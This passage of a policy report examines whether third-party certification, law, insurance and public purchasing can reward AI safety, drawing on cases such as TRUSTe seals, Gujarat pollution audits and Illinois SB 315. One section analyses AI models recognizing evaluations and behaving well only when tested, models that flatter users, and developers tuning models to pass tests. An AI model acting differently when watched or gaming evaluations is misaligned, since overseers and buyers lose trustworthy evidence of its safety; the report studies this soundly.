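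Buyers may eventually notice that unsafe sellers are getting certified, and pay less for certified products. Suppose half of all sellers are safe, and buyers would pay 3 more for a product they knew was safe than for an unsafe one. Certification costs a safe seller 1, and fooling the certifier costs an unsafe seller 2. Unsafe sellers will stop seeking certification until two-thirds of certified sellers are safe and the certificate adds only 2 to revenue. The certificate is then informative again, but a safe seller's gain from it has halved from 2 to 1. If fooling the certifier costs less than 1.5, all the unsafe sellers stay certified, because buyers who assume that uncertified products are unsafe will pay 1.5 more for an even chance of safety.

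An imperfect inspection can still deter unsafe sellers. Suppose they pay the same fee of 1 as everyone else but risk failing. On average, they lose by applying only if they fail more than two-thirds of the time. If a failure also costs them 6, perhaps because the certifier publishes it, a failure rate of about 23% is enough to deter them.

### Seals on websites

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether a well-known certificate met this standard. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal they could display to reassure visitors. Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with safety data on about half a million popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised, whose software gave each website a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites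 offered and checked them for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one, so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less if it displayed the seal. A test address given to one certified site, which promised free gifts, received 485 emails a week. Certified sites were still more likely to be untrustworthy after Edelman controlled for popularity and type. The difference was smaller but still significant among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

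TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, since it earned a fee only for sites it certified. It relied largely on what sites declared about themselves. Between 2003 and the study, it received 3,416 complaints and decided that none required a member to change anything.

None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but by January 2006 about 3.4% of its 1,554 members were. This trend is approximate because Edelman judged past members by their later behavior. He suggests that some visitors learned slowly and kept trusting the seal because of the reputation it had gained from its early members.

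TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both this and Edelman's results could be true, because TRUSTe's rules mainly covered privacy policies and didn't limit how much email a site sent or ban spyware from its downloads. Visitors apparently read the seal as a general promise of good behavior. Buyers could easily make the same mistake with an AI certificate that covered only a developer's record-keeping.

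A rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine required a closer examination of sites. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy, although the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant after Edelman controlled for other factors. BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applications and later stopped accepting new ones. Careful inspection may be hard to provide at scale, at least at the prices websites would pay.

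### When the inspector's customer wants to pass

The strongest evidence that better incentives make inspectors more honest comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories for two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed four things:

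1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory in the first year. Other factories paid an average of about 24,000, which was less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
3. A second team made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

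Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air. When the second team measured a sample of these factories, 59% of the team's readings were over the limit. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, which suggests that they made up numbers unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest cut theirs the most.

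Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives and not just better auditors. But the researchers introduced all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The audits also went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. If the audits had gone to customers instead, the factories might have faced less pressure.

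Rechecking reports deters lenient auditing only if an auditor has enough to lose. Suppose a lenient report would bring an auditor $100,000 in future business, and a second team rechecks one report in five. Honesty is more profitable only if getting caught would cost the auditor more than $500,000.

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a facility passed about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed.

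The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and service and repairs for a single car could bring in more than $2,000 a year.

The study wasn't an experiment, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But competition is the most likely explanation, because facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when other facilities were nearby.

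Each competitor has a small effect, but the total amount of cheating may be large. Earlier studies that Bennett and colleagues cite estimated that inspectors in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

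Drivers wanted to pass the emissions test more than they wanted an accurate result, because most of the harm from exhaust falls on other people. AI buyers' interests would also depend on who bears the harm. A bank that loses money when its AI system makes mistakes wants to know the true error rate, so it would value a strict auditor. A firm whose image generator could harm strangers may want a certificate only to satisfy regulators or journalists, in which case it would prefer a lenient auditor. Competition between auditors probably raises standards only when the people choosing them want accurate results.

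### Grades that buyers can see

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades on cards to display in their windows. The county already inspected restaurants, but customers had rarely seen the results. Jin and Leslie found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Before the cards, revenue had not responded to hygiene scores. Hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20%.

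Officials elsewhere often cited the finding about illness when they proposed restaurant grades. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that grading probably didn't cause the decline. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added cases of illness that doctors and laboratories had to report. These data showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California, mainly from contaminated eggs, that had peaked around 1994 and was fading when grading began.

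In 1998, salmonella cases per person fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 40% in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy in those years, they found an apparent benefit about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding of a decline relative to California as a whole. They agreed that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The outbreak seems a better explanation, because salmonella cases had begun to fall years before the first grade card, although an effect on nearby counties is possible, since some restaurant chains operate in several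 counties.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores. However, the original study had relied on the decline in illness to argue that scores rose because kitchens became cleaner, not just because inspectors became more generous. Without that evidence, generosity could explain some of the increase. The Transparency Policy Project cites Ho's earlier research, which found that grading led to inflated grades in San Diego and that New York inspectors scored inconsistently. So although the Los Angeles grades are good evidence that customers respond to a visible result, they are weak evidence that food became safer.

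How a grade is displayed also affects buyers' choices. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a study with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Adding hygiene scores to restaurants' Yelp pages reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low scorers relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on low scorers' pages reduced purchase intentions by another 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second warning. Similarly, a warning shown where a firm chooses its AI model might affect that choice more than the same result in a long technical report.

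If certificates are voluntary, buyers also have to decide what it means when a seller doesn't show one. In theory, the best sellers reveal their results first. Buyers then think less of the sellers that stay silent, so the next best reveal theirs too, until only the worst are silent. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, didn't follow this pattern after the county made grades voluntary in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that restaurants posted a grade online after only 58% of inspections, and that among A-grade restaurants, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The best restaurants may have stayed silent to show that they didn't need the grade. An AI developer with a strong reputation might do the same, so buyers couldn't assume that a system without a certificate was unsafe.

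Some evidence suggests that crash-test ratings affect car sales. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tests cars and publishes the results. In May 2013 the Subaru Forester won its top award for small SUVs, while the Jeep Patriot received the lowest rating in a new type of crash test. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, describes a survey of 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships over the following weeks. According to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, dealers said Forester sales had risen by 14% and Patriot sales had fallen by 2%.

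This is weak evidence about buyers, because the figures came from dealers and sales might have changed without the ratings. IIHS also has an interest in showing that its tests matter. But Brumbelow cites several studies that link good ratings to better outcomes in real crashes, so buyers have some assurance that the tests measure safety.

### What made certificates work

| Scheme | Who chose and paid the inspector | Who checked the results | Who saw the results | What happened |
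|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seals | The website | Almost nobody | Visitors, as a seal | Certified sites were less trustworthy |
| Gujarat audits, old system | The factory | Almost nobody | The regulator | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Researchers, with a central pool | A second team, for 20% of readings | The regulator | False reports fell by about 80%, and pollution fell |
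| New York emissions tests | The driver | The state, at least once a year per facility | The driver and the state | Inspectors with more competitors were more lenient |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | The county | No regular recheck in the study | Diners, in the window | Scores rose and revenue responded, but the effect on illness is doubtful |
| IIHS crash ratings | Insurers | Researchers, using real crashes | Car buyers | Dealers reported higher sales of a highly rated car |

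These industries differ too much for the table to prove what causes success, but it suggests that rechecking alone isn't enough. New York audited every garage at least once a year and suspended or revoked 175 licenses in 2010, yet garages with more competitors were still more lenient. Drivers chose their own inspectors, so a garage could attract business by being lenient.

Duflo and colleagues argue that their changes reinforced one another. A factory could have bribed even an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody had rechecked the results. Rechecking alone would have left auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Assigning auditors wouldn't have helped much if the fee had been too low to cover the measurements.

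AI developers could use a similar system. They could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use the money to assign evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their tests. The audits promised in the White House accord of September 2026 will be more informative if developers can't replace an evaluator who reports unfavorable results. But qualified evaluators are scarce, and some of those best able to audit a developer may have recently worked for it or a competitor.

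### Can anyone measure AI safety well enough?

Even an honest evaluator can mislead buyers if the test doesn't measure safety. In Gujarat's pollution audits, a second team could check the first auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. AI evaluators have no such standard measurement for many important risks, and two careful teams could reasonably disagree about whether a model's answer was deceptive. If such disagreements are large, paying evaluators to agree with a second team may just reward them for guessing what that team will say.

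AI models are easier to retest than factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model, and a second team can repeat every test on it. This makes it much easier to discover whether an evaluator invented results, but it doesn't help if customers get a different version from the one tested.

A certificate can easily go out of date, because developers keep changing their models after release. For example, the update that made GPT-4o flatter people would have made a certificate for the previous version out of date. Firms that deploy a model also add their own instructions, connect it to their records and sometimes train it further. Further training can undo the model's safety training, as it did in experiments by Huang and colleagues. IIHS rates a complete car, but a certificate for an AI model would be more like one for an engine that buyers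 install in vehicles of their own design.

A certificate could expire whenever the developer makes a significant change. However, if an evaluation costs $500,000 and a developer releases a new version every two months, certification costs $3 million a year. A large developer could easily afford this, but for a small developer with a safe system, the certificate might cost more than it brings in. Buyers would then see certificates mainly on large developers' models, and would learn more about a developer's size than its safety. Running automatic tests after small updates and full evaluations only after large ones would reduce the cost.

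Models that recognize tests are a more serious problem. Carmakers have shown that a product can pass a test by detecting it. *The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the urge for collective punishment*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, describes how Volkswagen's software recognized an official emissions test and turned on the pollution controls. On the road, some of the company's diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found high emissions from diesel cars by testing them on the road.

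Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently during emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to do this without anyone intending it, since models recognize tests more often than they used to.

An audit can miss many unsafe models if they recognize that they are being tested. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 5% of certain tempting situations, and an evaluator tests it in 200 of them. If the model can't recognize the test, the evaluator should see about 10 failures on average and is almost certain to see at least one. If the model recognizes the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the evaluator should see only about one failure on average. Even if a single failure means rejection, about 37% of such models will pass because the evaluator sees no failures.

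In the earlier example, a test that caught 63% of unsafe sellers was slightly too weak to deter them from applying, unless failing also harmed them. Publishing failed evaluations would help, because even a fairly unreliable test can deter unsafe sellers if failing it does them enough damage. But a developer that doesn't know its model is unsafe will apply anyway, and more than a third of such models would pass.

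Evaluators could study records of how people actually use a model, which is the AI equivalent of testing cars on the road. Real users' requests don't look like tests, so they are less likely to trigger behavior that a model shows only when tested. But evaluators would need access to private conversations, and the rare failures that matter most might not appear even in a large sample. Developers could let outside evaluators search their records under strict privacy rules, though customers such as hospitals may refuse to take part.

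A developer can also tune a model to a test without making it safer. If the developer knows the test questions, it can train the model on similar ones until it passes, and the model may still fail on other kinds of questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports a similar warning from Leslie that if American health insurers were graded, they might change their behavior to get the best grade, even if the criteria weren't the right ones for them.

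A developer can improve its score even without training on the test. Suppose it makes ten versions of a model, each of which fails 2% of the time, and tests each on 500 questions. The average version will fail about 10 questions, but the best will fail only 5 or 6 by luck. The developer can then report a failure rate of about 1.1% for a model whose real rate is 2%. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping their questions secret, allowing only one attempt and testing the version that customers use.

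Keeping test questions secret helps less when developers can prepare for the general type of test. Developers want to use AI auditors such as Petri to improve their models, so a good score may partly reflect practice if an outside evaluator certifies models with the same tool. Developers can also learn what a hidden test measures from its results, which makes the test less useful over time.

These problems affect some safety properties much more than others. An evaluator can measure fairly well how often a model makes up facts, refuses harmless requests or obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents, because a few thousand trials will produce plenty of failures. For these properties, a certificate could state the failure rate, the version tested and the test date.

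When failures are rare or concealed, it is more honest for a certificate to describe what the evaluator did than to declare the system safe. It might state that an independent team with full access to a particular version spent six weeks looking for sabotage and found none. That would be useful to a bank whose staff understand the limits of such a search. If the developer reduced the certificate to a seal on its website, customers would probably assume it meant far more, as visitors to sites with TRUSTe's seal did.

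## How can law, insurance and public purchasing make AI safety pay?

A certificate helps a careful developer only if something depends on having it. Customers can supply that reward by choosing certified systems, but they have little reason to when the harm falls on strangers. Governments can make a check a condition of selling, fine developers that skip it, or prefer verified systems when they buy. Insurers can charge careful firms less. The main instruments of 2026 differ a lot in what they offer:

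| Instrument | Who checks | What they check | What a compliant firm gains | What others lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the seller; an outside body for some products | Risk management, records, human oversight, accuracy and security | Access to the EU market | That access, and up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor that the developer hires | Whether a large developer follows the law and its own safety plan | Legal operation and a published audit | Fines |
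| California SB 813 | A state-designated auditor, if a developer wants one | Risks of an AI system, by criteria due in 2028 | Evidence to use in court | Nothing directly |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether a company's own controls work | Perhaps some reputation | Nothing in law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification company | How an organization manages AI | A certificate to show customers | Contracts with customers that ask for it |
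| AIUC-1 | An outside auditor and technical testers | An AI agent's safeguards | A certificate, and possibly insurance | The same |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | Whatever the insurer asks about | Cover, and perhaps a lower premium | Cover for AI, or a higher premium |

### Access to the European market

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or perform a safety function in a medical device. A company that wants to sell such a system must manage the system's risks, keep records, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. If it meets these requirements, it can sell the system in all 27 member countries.

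Article 40 offers companies an easier way to show that they have done this. European standards bodies write technical standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's official journal. If a system follows one of these harmonized standards, authorities presume that it meets the duties the standard covers (the presumption of conformity), unless they can prove otherwise. A company can still sell a system that doesn't follow the standards, but it has to show by other means that the system meets those duties.

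Suppose following the standards costs a company €2 million. Making its own case for compliance costs €3 million, with a 10% chance that the authorities reject it and require a €20 million redesign. Making its own case therefore costs €5 million on average, €3 million more than following the standards.

This rewards a company for following the standard, which makes its product safer only if the standard is good. Companies check most high-risk systems themselves. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a company that follows the standards in full can skip the outside inspection it would otherwise need. When an outside body does inspect a system, the company usually chooses and pays it, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

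The Act's fines can outweigh what a developer saves by neglecting its duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue for breaking most high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for using AI in ways that the Act bans. The higher of the two amounts applies, except for small companies, where the lower one does. For a developer with €20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is €600 million. If neglecting a duty saved it €4 million a year, a 0.7% yearly chance of the full fine would mean an expected loss of €4.2 million, more than the saving. Authorities may well impose much less than the maximum, and they would then have to catch offenders more often to deter neglect.

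The duties were supposed to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for AI inside regulated products. The EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, largely because the harmonized standards weren't ready. A company that was already spending €2 million a year to meet the first deadline will spend about €2.7 million during the 16-month delay before its rivals have to start. The delay also gives companies some reason to put off compliance in case there is another.

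Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. Until harmonized standards exist, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice under Article 56, though this doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following harmonized standards would.

### Illinois checks whether developers keep their promises

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

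The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each has to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. The developer then has to hire an auditor every year.

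The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own plan, but the Act doesn't say how safe a model has to be. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of testing before each release and does 180, while another promises "appropriate testing" and does 50. The auditor may have to report a deviation by the first developer and find nothing wrong with the second. A developer could therefore look safer to customers by promising less, unless they read the plans as well as the audits.

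A bank choosing between two models would learn more from their audit reports than from a seal. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, and may leave out only material such as trade secrets and security details. The report must describe any material deviations, name the people who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature.

The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. But the developer chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year, so a lenient auditor can attract business just as a lenient garage can. The Act doesn't provide for a second team to repeat any of the audit work.

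The penalties are also small. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a technology vendor's summary, puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek them. A developer that saved $4 million a year by breaking the law would save more than it paid in fines, even if the state caught it every time. In the game between users and developers, safety lasted without checking only when the penalty was higher than the cost of safety. In Illinois, the incentive to be safe will probably have to come more from the published report than from the fine.

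### California removed the reward

An early version of California's SB 813 offered a much larger incentive. The state's attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes this version and the later ones.

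Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in such cases. If the presumption halved that, certification would be worth $25 million a year to the developer, far more than most audits would cost. But injured people would receive $25 million less, and the developer would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

Legislators had dropped the presumption by the summer of 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a draft with a state commission and two kinds of standards, a minimum one for complying with the law and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond it. The advanced standard could have helped careful developers stand out, but legislators dropped it too.

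The enacted law, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 9, requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Hiring one of these auditors is voluntary. The agency also has to state prominently that publishing its criteria doesn't mean it endorses any AI system.

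All that remains of the legal reward is a sentence making the fact that an audit was performed to a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Because the sentence refers to performing an audit, not passing one, an audit that found serious problems could presumably help the injured person instead. American courts already generally consider evidence that a company followed industry standards, so the law may add little to what a careful developer could argue without it.

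The law also doesn't ensure that buyers learn which systems did well. A verification organization must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but not on the results of its assessments. The law lets a developer advertise a good result without requiring it to publish a bad one.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, they will have to register with the state before selling audits of compliance with its AI laws, and the public will be able to report misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators loosened the limits on auditors going to work for developers. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a developer for a year after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. It also bars them from auditing a company if their ties to it would reasonably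 be expected to impair their judgment. An auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit still has a reason to be lenient.

### Federal checks that buyers cannot see

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

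1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats.
2. Have an internal team check that the monitoring works.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing". The companies accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. The auditors report to the company's board, and the Accord doesn't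 promise customers a copy of the auditors' reports.

Signing can't help customers choose among the six companies either, because all six signed. But if one of them later broke its commitments publicly, customers and regulators could hold it to what it signed.

In June 2026 the president ordered a separate, voluntary federal review of advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The government hasn't published the framework for the review, though a coalition letter from ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged it to do so. Without the framework, customers can't tell what a review covered, and a developer that did well in one has little evidence to show them.

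Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further in one respect. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, both have committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and letting them publish findings without the companies' editorial control. The article adds that AI companies have often paid these evaluators for other work and hired away their staff. It recommends that the companies fund a nonprofit to pay evaluators, rather than paying them directly, much like the central pool in Gujarat.

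### Private certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages AI, including who is responsible, how risks are assessed and how mistakes are corrected. A certification company audits these arrangements, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of a contract.

The certificate describes the organization, not its models, so two developers could both hold it even if one's model made ten times as many errors as the other's. Good management probably reduces errors over time, but the certification companies that argue this also sell the audits. The certificate also doesn't give a company the EU's presumption of conformity, and European bodies have been writing a separate management standard for that purpose.

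AIUC-1 focuses more on the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, created this standard for AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and wider harm to society. It combines an audit of a firm's policies with technical tests of the agent, which testers repeat during the year because agents change. A firm with a customer service agent might have to show that the agent resists malicious instructions and doesn't reveal other customers' data.

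AIUC also arranges insurance for agents that meet the standard. In principle this is a better incentive than TRUSTe's, because an insurer that approves an unsafe agent has to pay for the damage. But young insurance companies often sell policies on behalf of larger insurers. If the larger insurers pay most of the claims, the company selling the policies can profit from approving too many agents. AIUC's founders argue that insurers will make AI safer as they once made buildings and cars safer. They may be right, but the argument also helps them sell insurance, and the scheme is too new to have much of a claims record.

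### How a premium can reward safety

In the invented example, an insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay each firm $4 million a year without the safety feature and $2 million with it. If it charges the same premium either way, a firm saves nothing by choosing the safer model, so insurance has weakened the incentive to buy safety. If the insurer takes at least $400,000 off each of the ten customers' premiums, their combined savings cover the $4 million feature. The insurer also gains as long as the discount per customer is less than $2 million.

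An insurer may also be better placed than its customers to find out which systems are safe, because it can pool their failure reports. If 300 customers each give a system 10,000 tasks a month, the insurer could collect as much evidence about one-in-a-million failures in one month as a single customer could in 25 years, provided that all the customers use the same version and report their failures.

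Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers benefit from describing AI as unusually risky, which helps them justify exclusions and sell separate AI policies at a higher price. Still, an exclusion can increase demand for safety, because the insured firm then bears losses that its insurer used to cover.

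Liability works only for firms that could pay the damages. A firm with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, even if a failure would do $200 million in damage. Halving its annual chance of failure from 2% to 1% therefore saves it an expected $50,000 a year, rather than the $2 million it would save if it could pay in full. A law requiring such firms to buy insurance would help, because the insurer would owe the damages and would charge for the risk.

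Premiums also reflect only the harm that someone can make a policyholder pay for. If injured third parties can't trace their injuries to a particular AI system, or have no right to sue, the insurer doesn't pay and has no reason to offer a discount for preventing such injuries.

### Losses that are too rare or too large

Suppose 1,000 insured firms use one AI system and 1,000 use another. The first causes a serious loss at one firm in 2,000 each year, and the second at one in 1,000. In one year, the insurer expects an average of half a claim from the first group and one from the second. There is about a 53% chance that the safer system produces at least as many claims as the other. Developers would probably replace both systems before the claims showed which was safer. The insurer could base premiums on test results instead, but it would then depend on evaluators and be exposed to all the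 difficulties of evaluation.

Large losses are a different problem, especially when they happen together. An insurer relies on only a few of its customers having large losses in the same year. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $20 million will almost always be enough. But if all the firms use the same model and one flaw hits them all at once, the insurer needs $1 billion.

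The expected loss is still $10,000 per firm, but holding money in reserve is expensive. If reserves cost 8% a year, a firm's premium rises from about $10,800 to $89,200, leaving aside other costs and profit. Few firms would pay that to cover an expected loss of $10,000. The insurer could cap its payouts at a low amount, but then neither the largest losses nor any feature that prevents them would affect the premium.

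A catastrophe of the kind that Illinois defines could exceed what any single insurer would cover, and nobody could pay for one that killed millions of people. For nuclear accidents, American law requires each operator to buy a fixed amount of private insurance, makes all operators contribute after a larger accident, and caps their total liability. A similar arrangement would at least give AI developers a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' failures, but they wouldn't have to pay for damage above the cap.

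### Tax credits

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that rewards are more realistic than penalties as long as American politics is hostile to regulation. Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal propose a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidized research on rare diseases. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on. He thinks AI developers are in a similar position. By his account, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured but gave the team 1–2%.

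A regulator can tell fairly easily whether a drug treats a rare disease. Safety research is harder to identify, partly because a model's scores on many safety tests rise with its general capability. With a 20% credit, a developer that relabeled $100 million of its ordinary research as safety work would receive $20 million without changing that research. Arbel replies that it would be irrational for a developer to risk its reputation on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But relabeling takes little more than paperwork, so the credit would depend heavily on the audits that he and Eyal also propose.

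He suggests another credit for customers, which might give a firm back 10% of what it spends on a certified AI system. This could give customers a reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers, which they otherwise ignore. In the version of the invented example where most of the damage falls on strangers, customers would pay only $2 million for a feature that costs $4 million. If each of the ten customers spends $3 million a year on the model, the credit is worth $3 million to them in total, so the developer can charge them up to $5 million for the feature. The government would spend $3 million to prevent $20 million in expected damage. If the developer could get certified without the feature, the government would still spend the $3 million but wouldn't prevent any of that damage.

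Arbel also recommends prizes, arguing that researchers care about status and can't easily fake it. He cites a federal workplace safety program whose members have injury rates about 50% below the average for their industries. But careful employers are more likely to join, so the program may explain only part of the difference.

### Public purchasing

Governments have a reason to pay for safety that private customers lack, because the third parties who might be harmed are often their own citizens. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give verified developers priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. The US government already does something similar for cloud software, where federal agencies generally have to use services that have passed a common security review called FedRAMP.

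Government purchasing rules can also affect the AI systems that other customers buy. A developer that trains a safer model to win a federal contract will probably sell the same model to everyone else, since training a second one is expensive. Safety measures that the developer can switch on for one customer, such as a stricter filter, may not reach the others.

Some private buyers could do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations lists finance, health care and life sciences among the largest purchasers of AI, and suggests that they take the lead in pacing their own use of it. If the main banks all asked for the same evaluation, a developer would have to pay for it only once. But a buyer can also use its buying power against a developer's safety limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

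### Do strict rules spread or drive developers away?

A developer that faces a strict rule in one region can follow it only there, follow it everywhere, or leave the region. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year in Europe, and a European rule costs it $10 million to follow. Applying the rule worldwide would cost another $5 million, while maintaining a separate European version would cost $8 million, so the developer will apply the rule worldwide. If a separate version cost only $2 million, it would keep two versions. If the rule cost more than $50 million, it would leave Europe.

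Rules about how developers train and test their models are therefore the most likely to spread, because a developer does this work once for all its customers. Rules about what users see are easier to keep local.

Companies have responded to regulators both by changing their products and by withholding them. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored it about a month later after adding privacy information and age checks. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Companies have an interest in threatening to withhold products, so their explanations are weak evidence of what a rule costs them. Two cases also can't show which response is more common.

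Rules can also spread when lawmakers copy them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to use the same basic template. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law if that law is at least as strict and requires independent audits. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would let some developers satisfy one of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Article 56 rules. Shared rules lower the cost of operating in several places, which makes it less attractive for developers to leave any one of them.

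Under the Illinois law, from 2027 a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. To avoid the law, it would have to give up its Illinois customers as well as move its offices out of the state.

### Do the rules protect the largest developers?

Leading developers have asked for some of these rules. The Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties, and for the power to block the release of models that fail. Critics suspect that large developers support such rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. If an audit costs $5 million, it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion.

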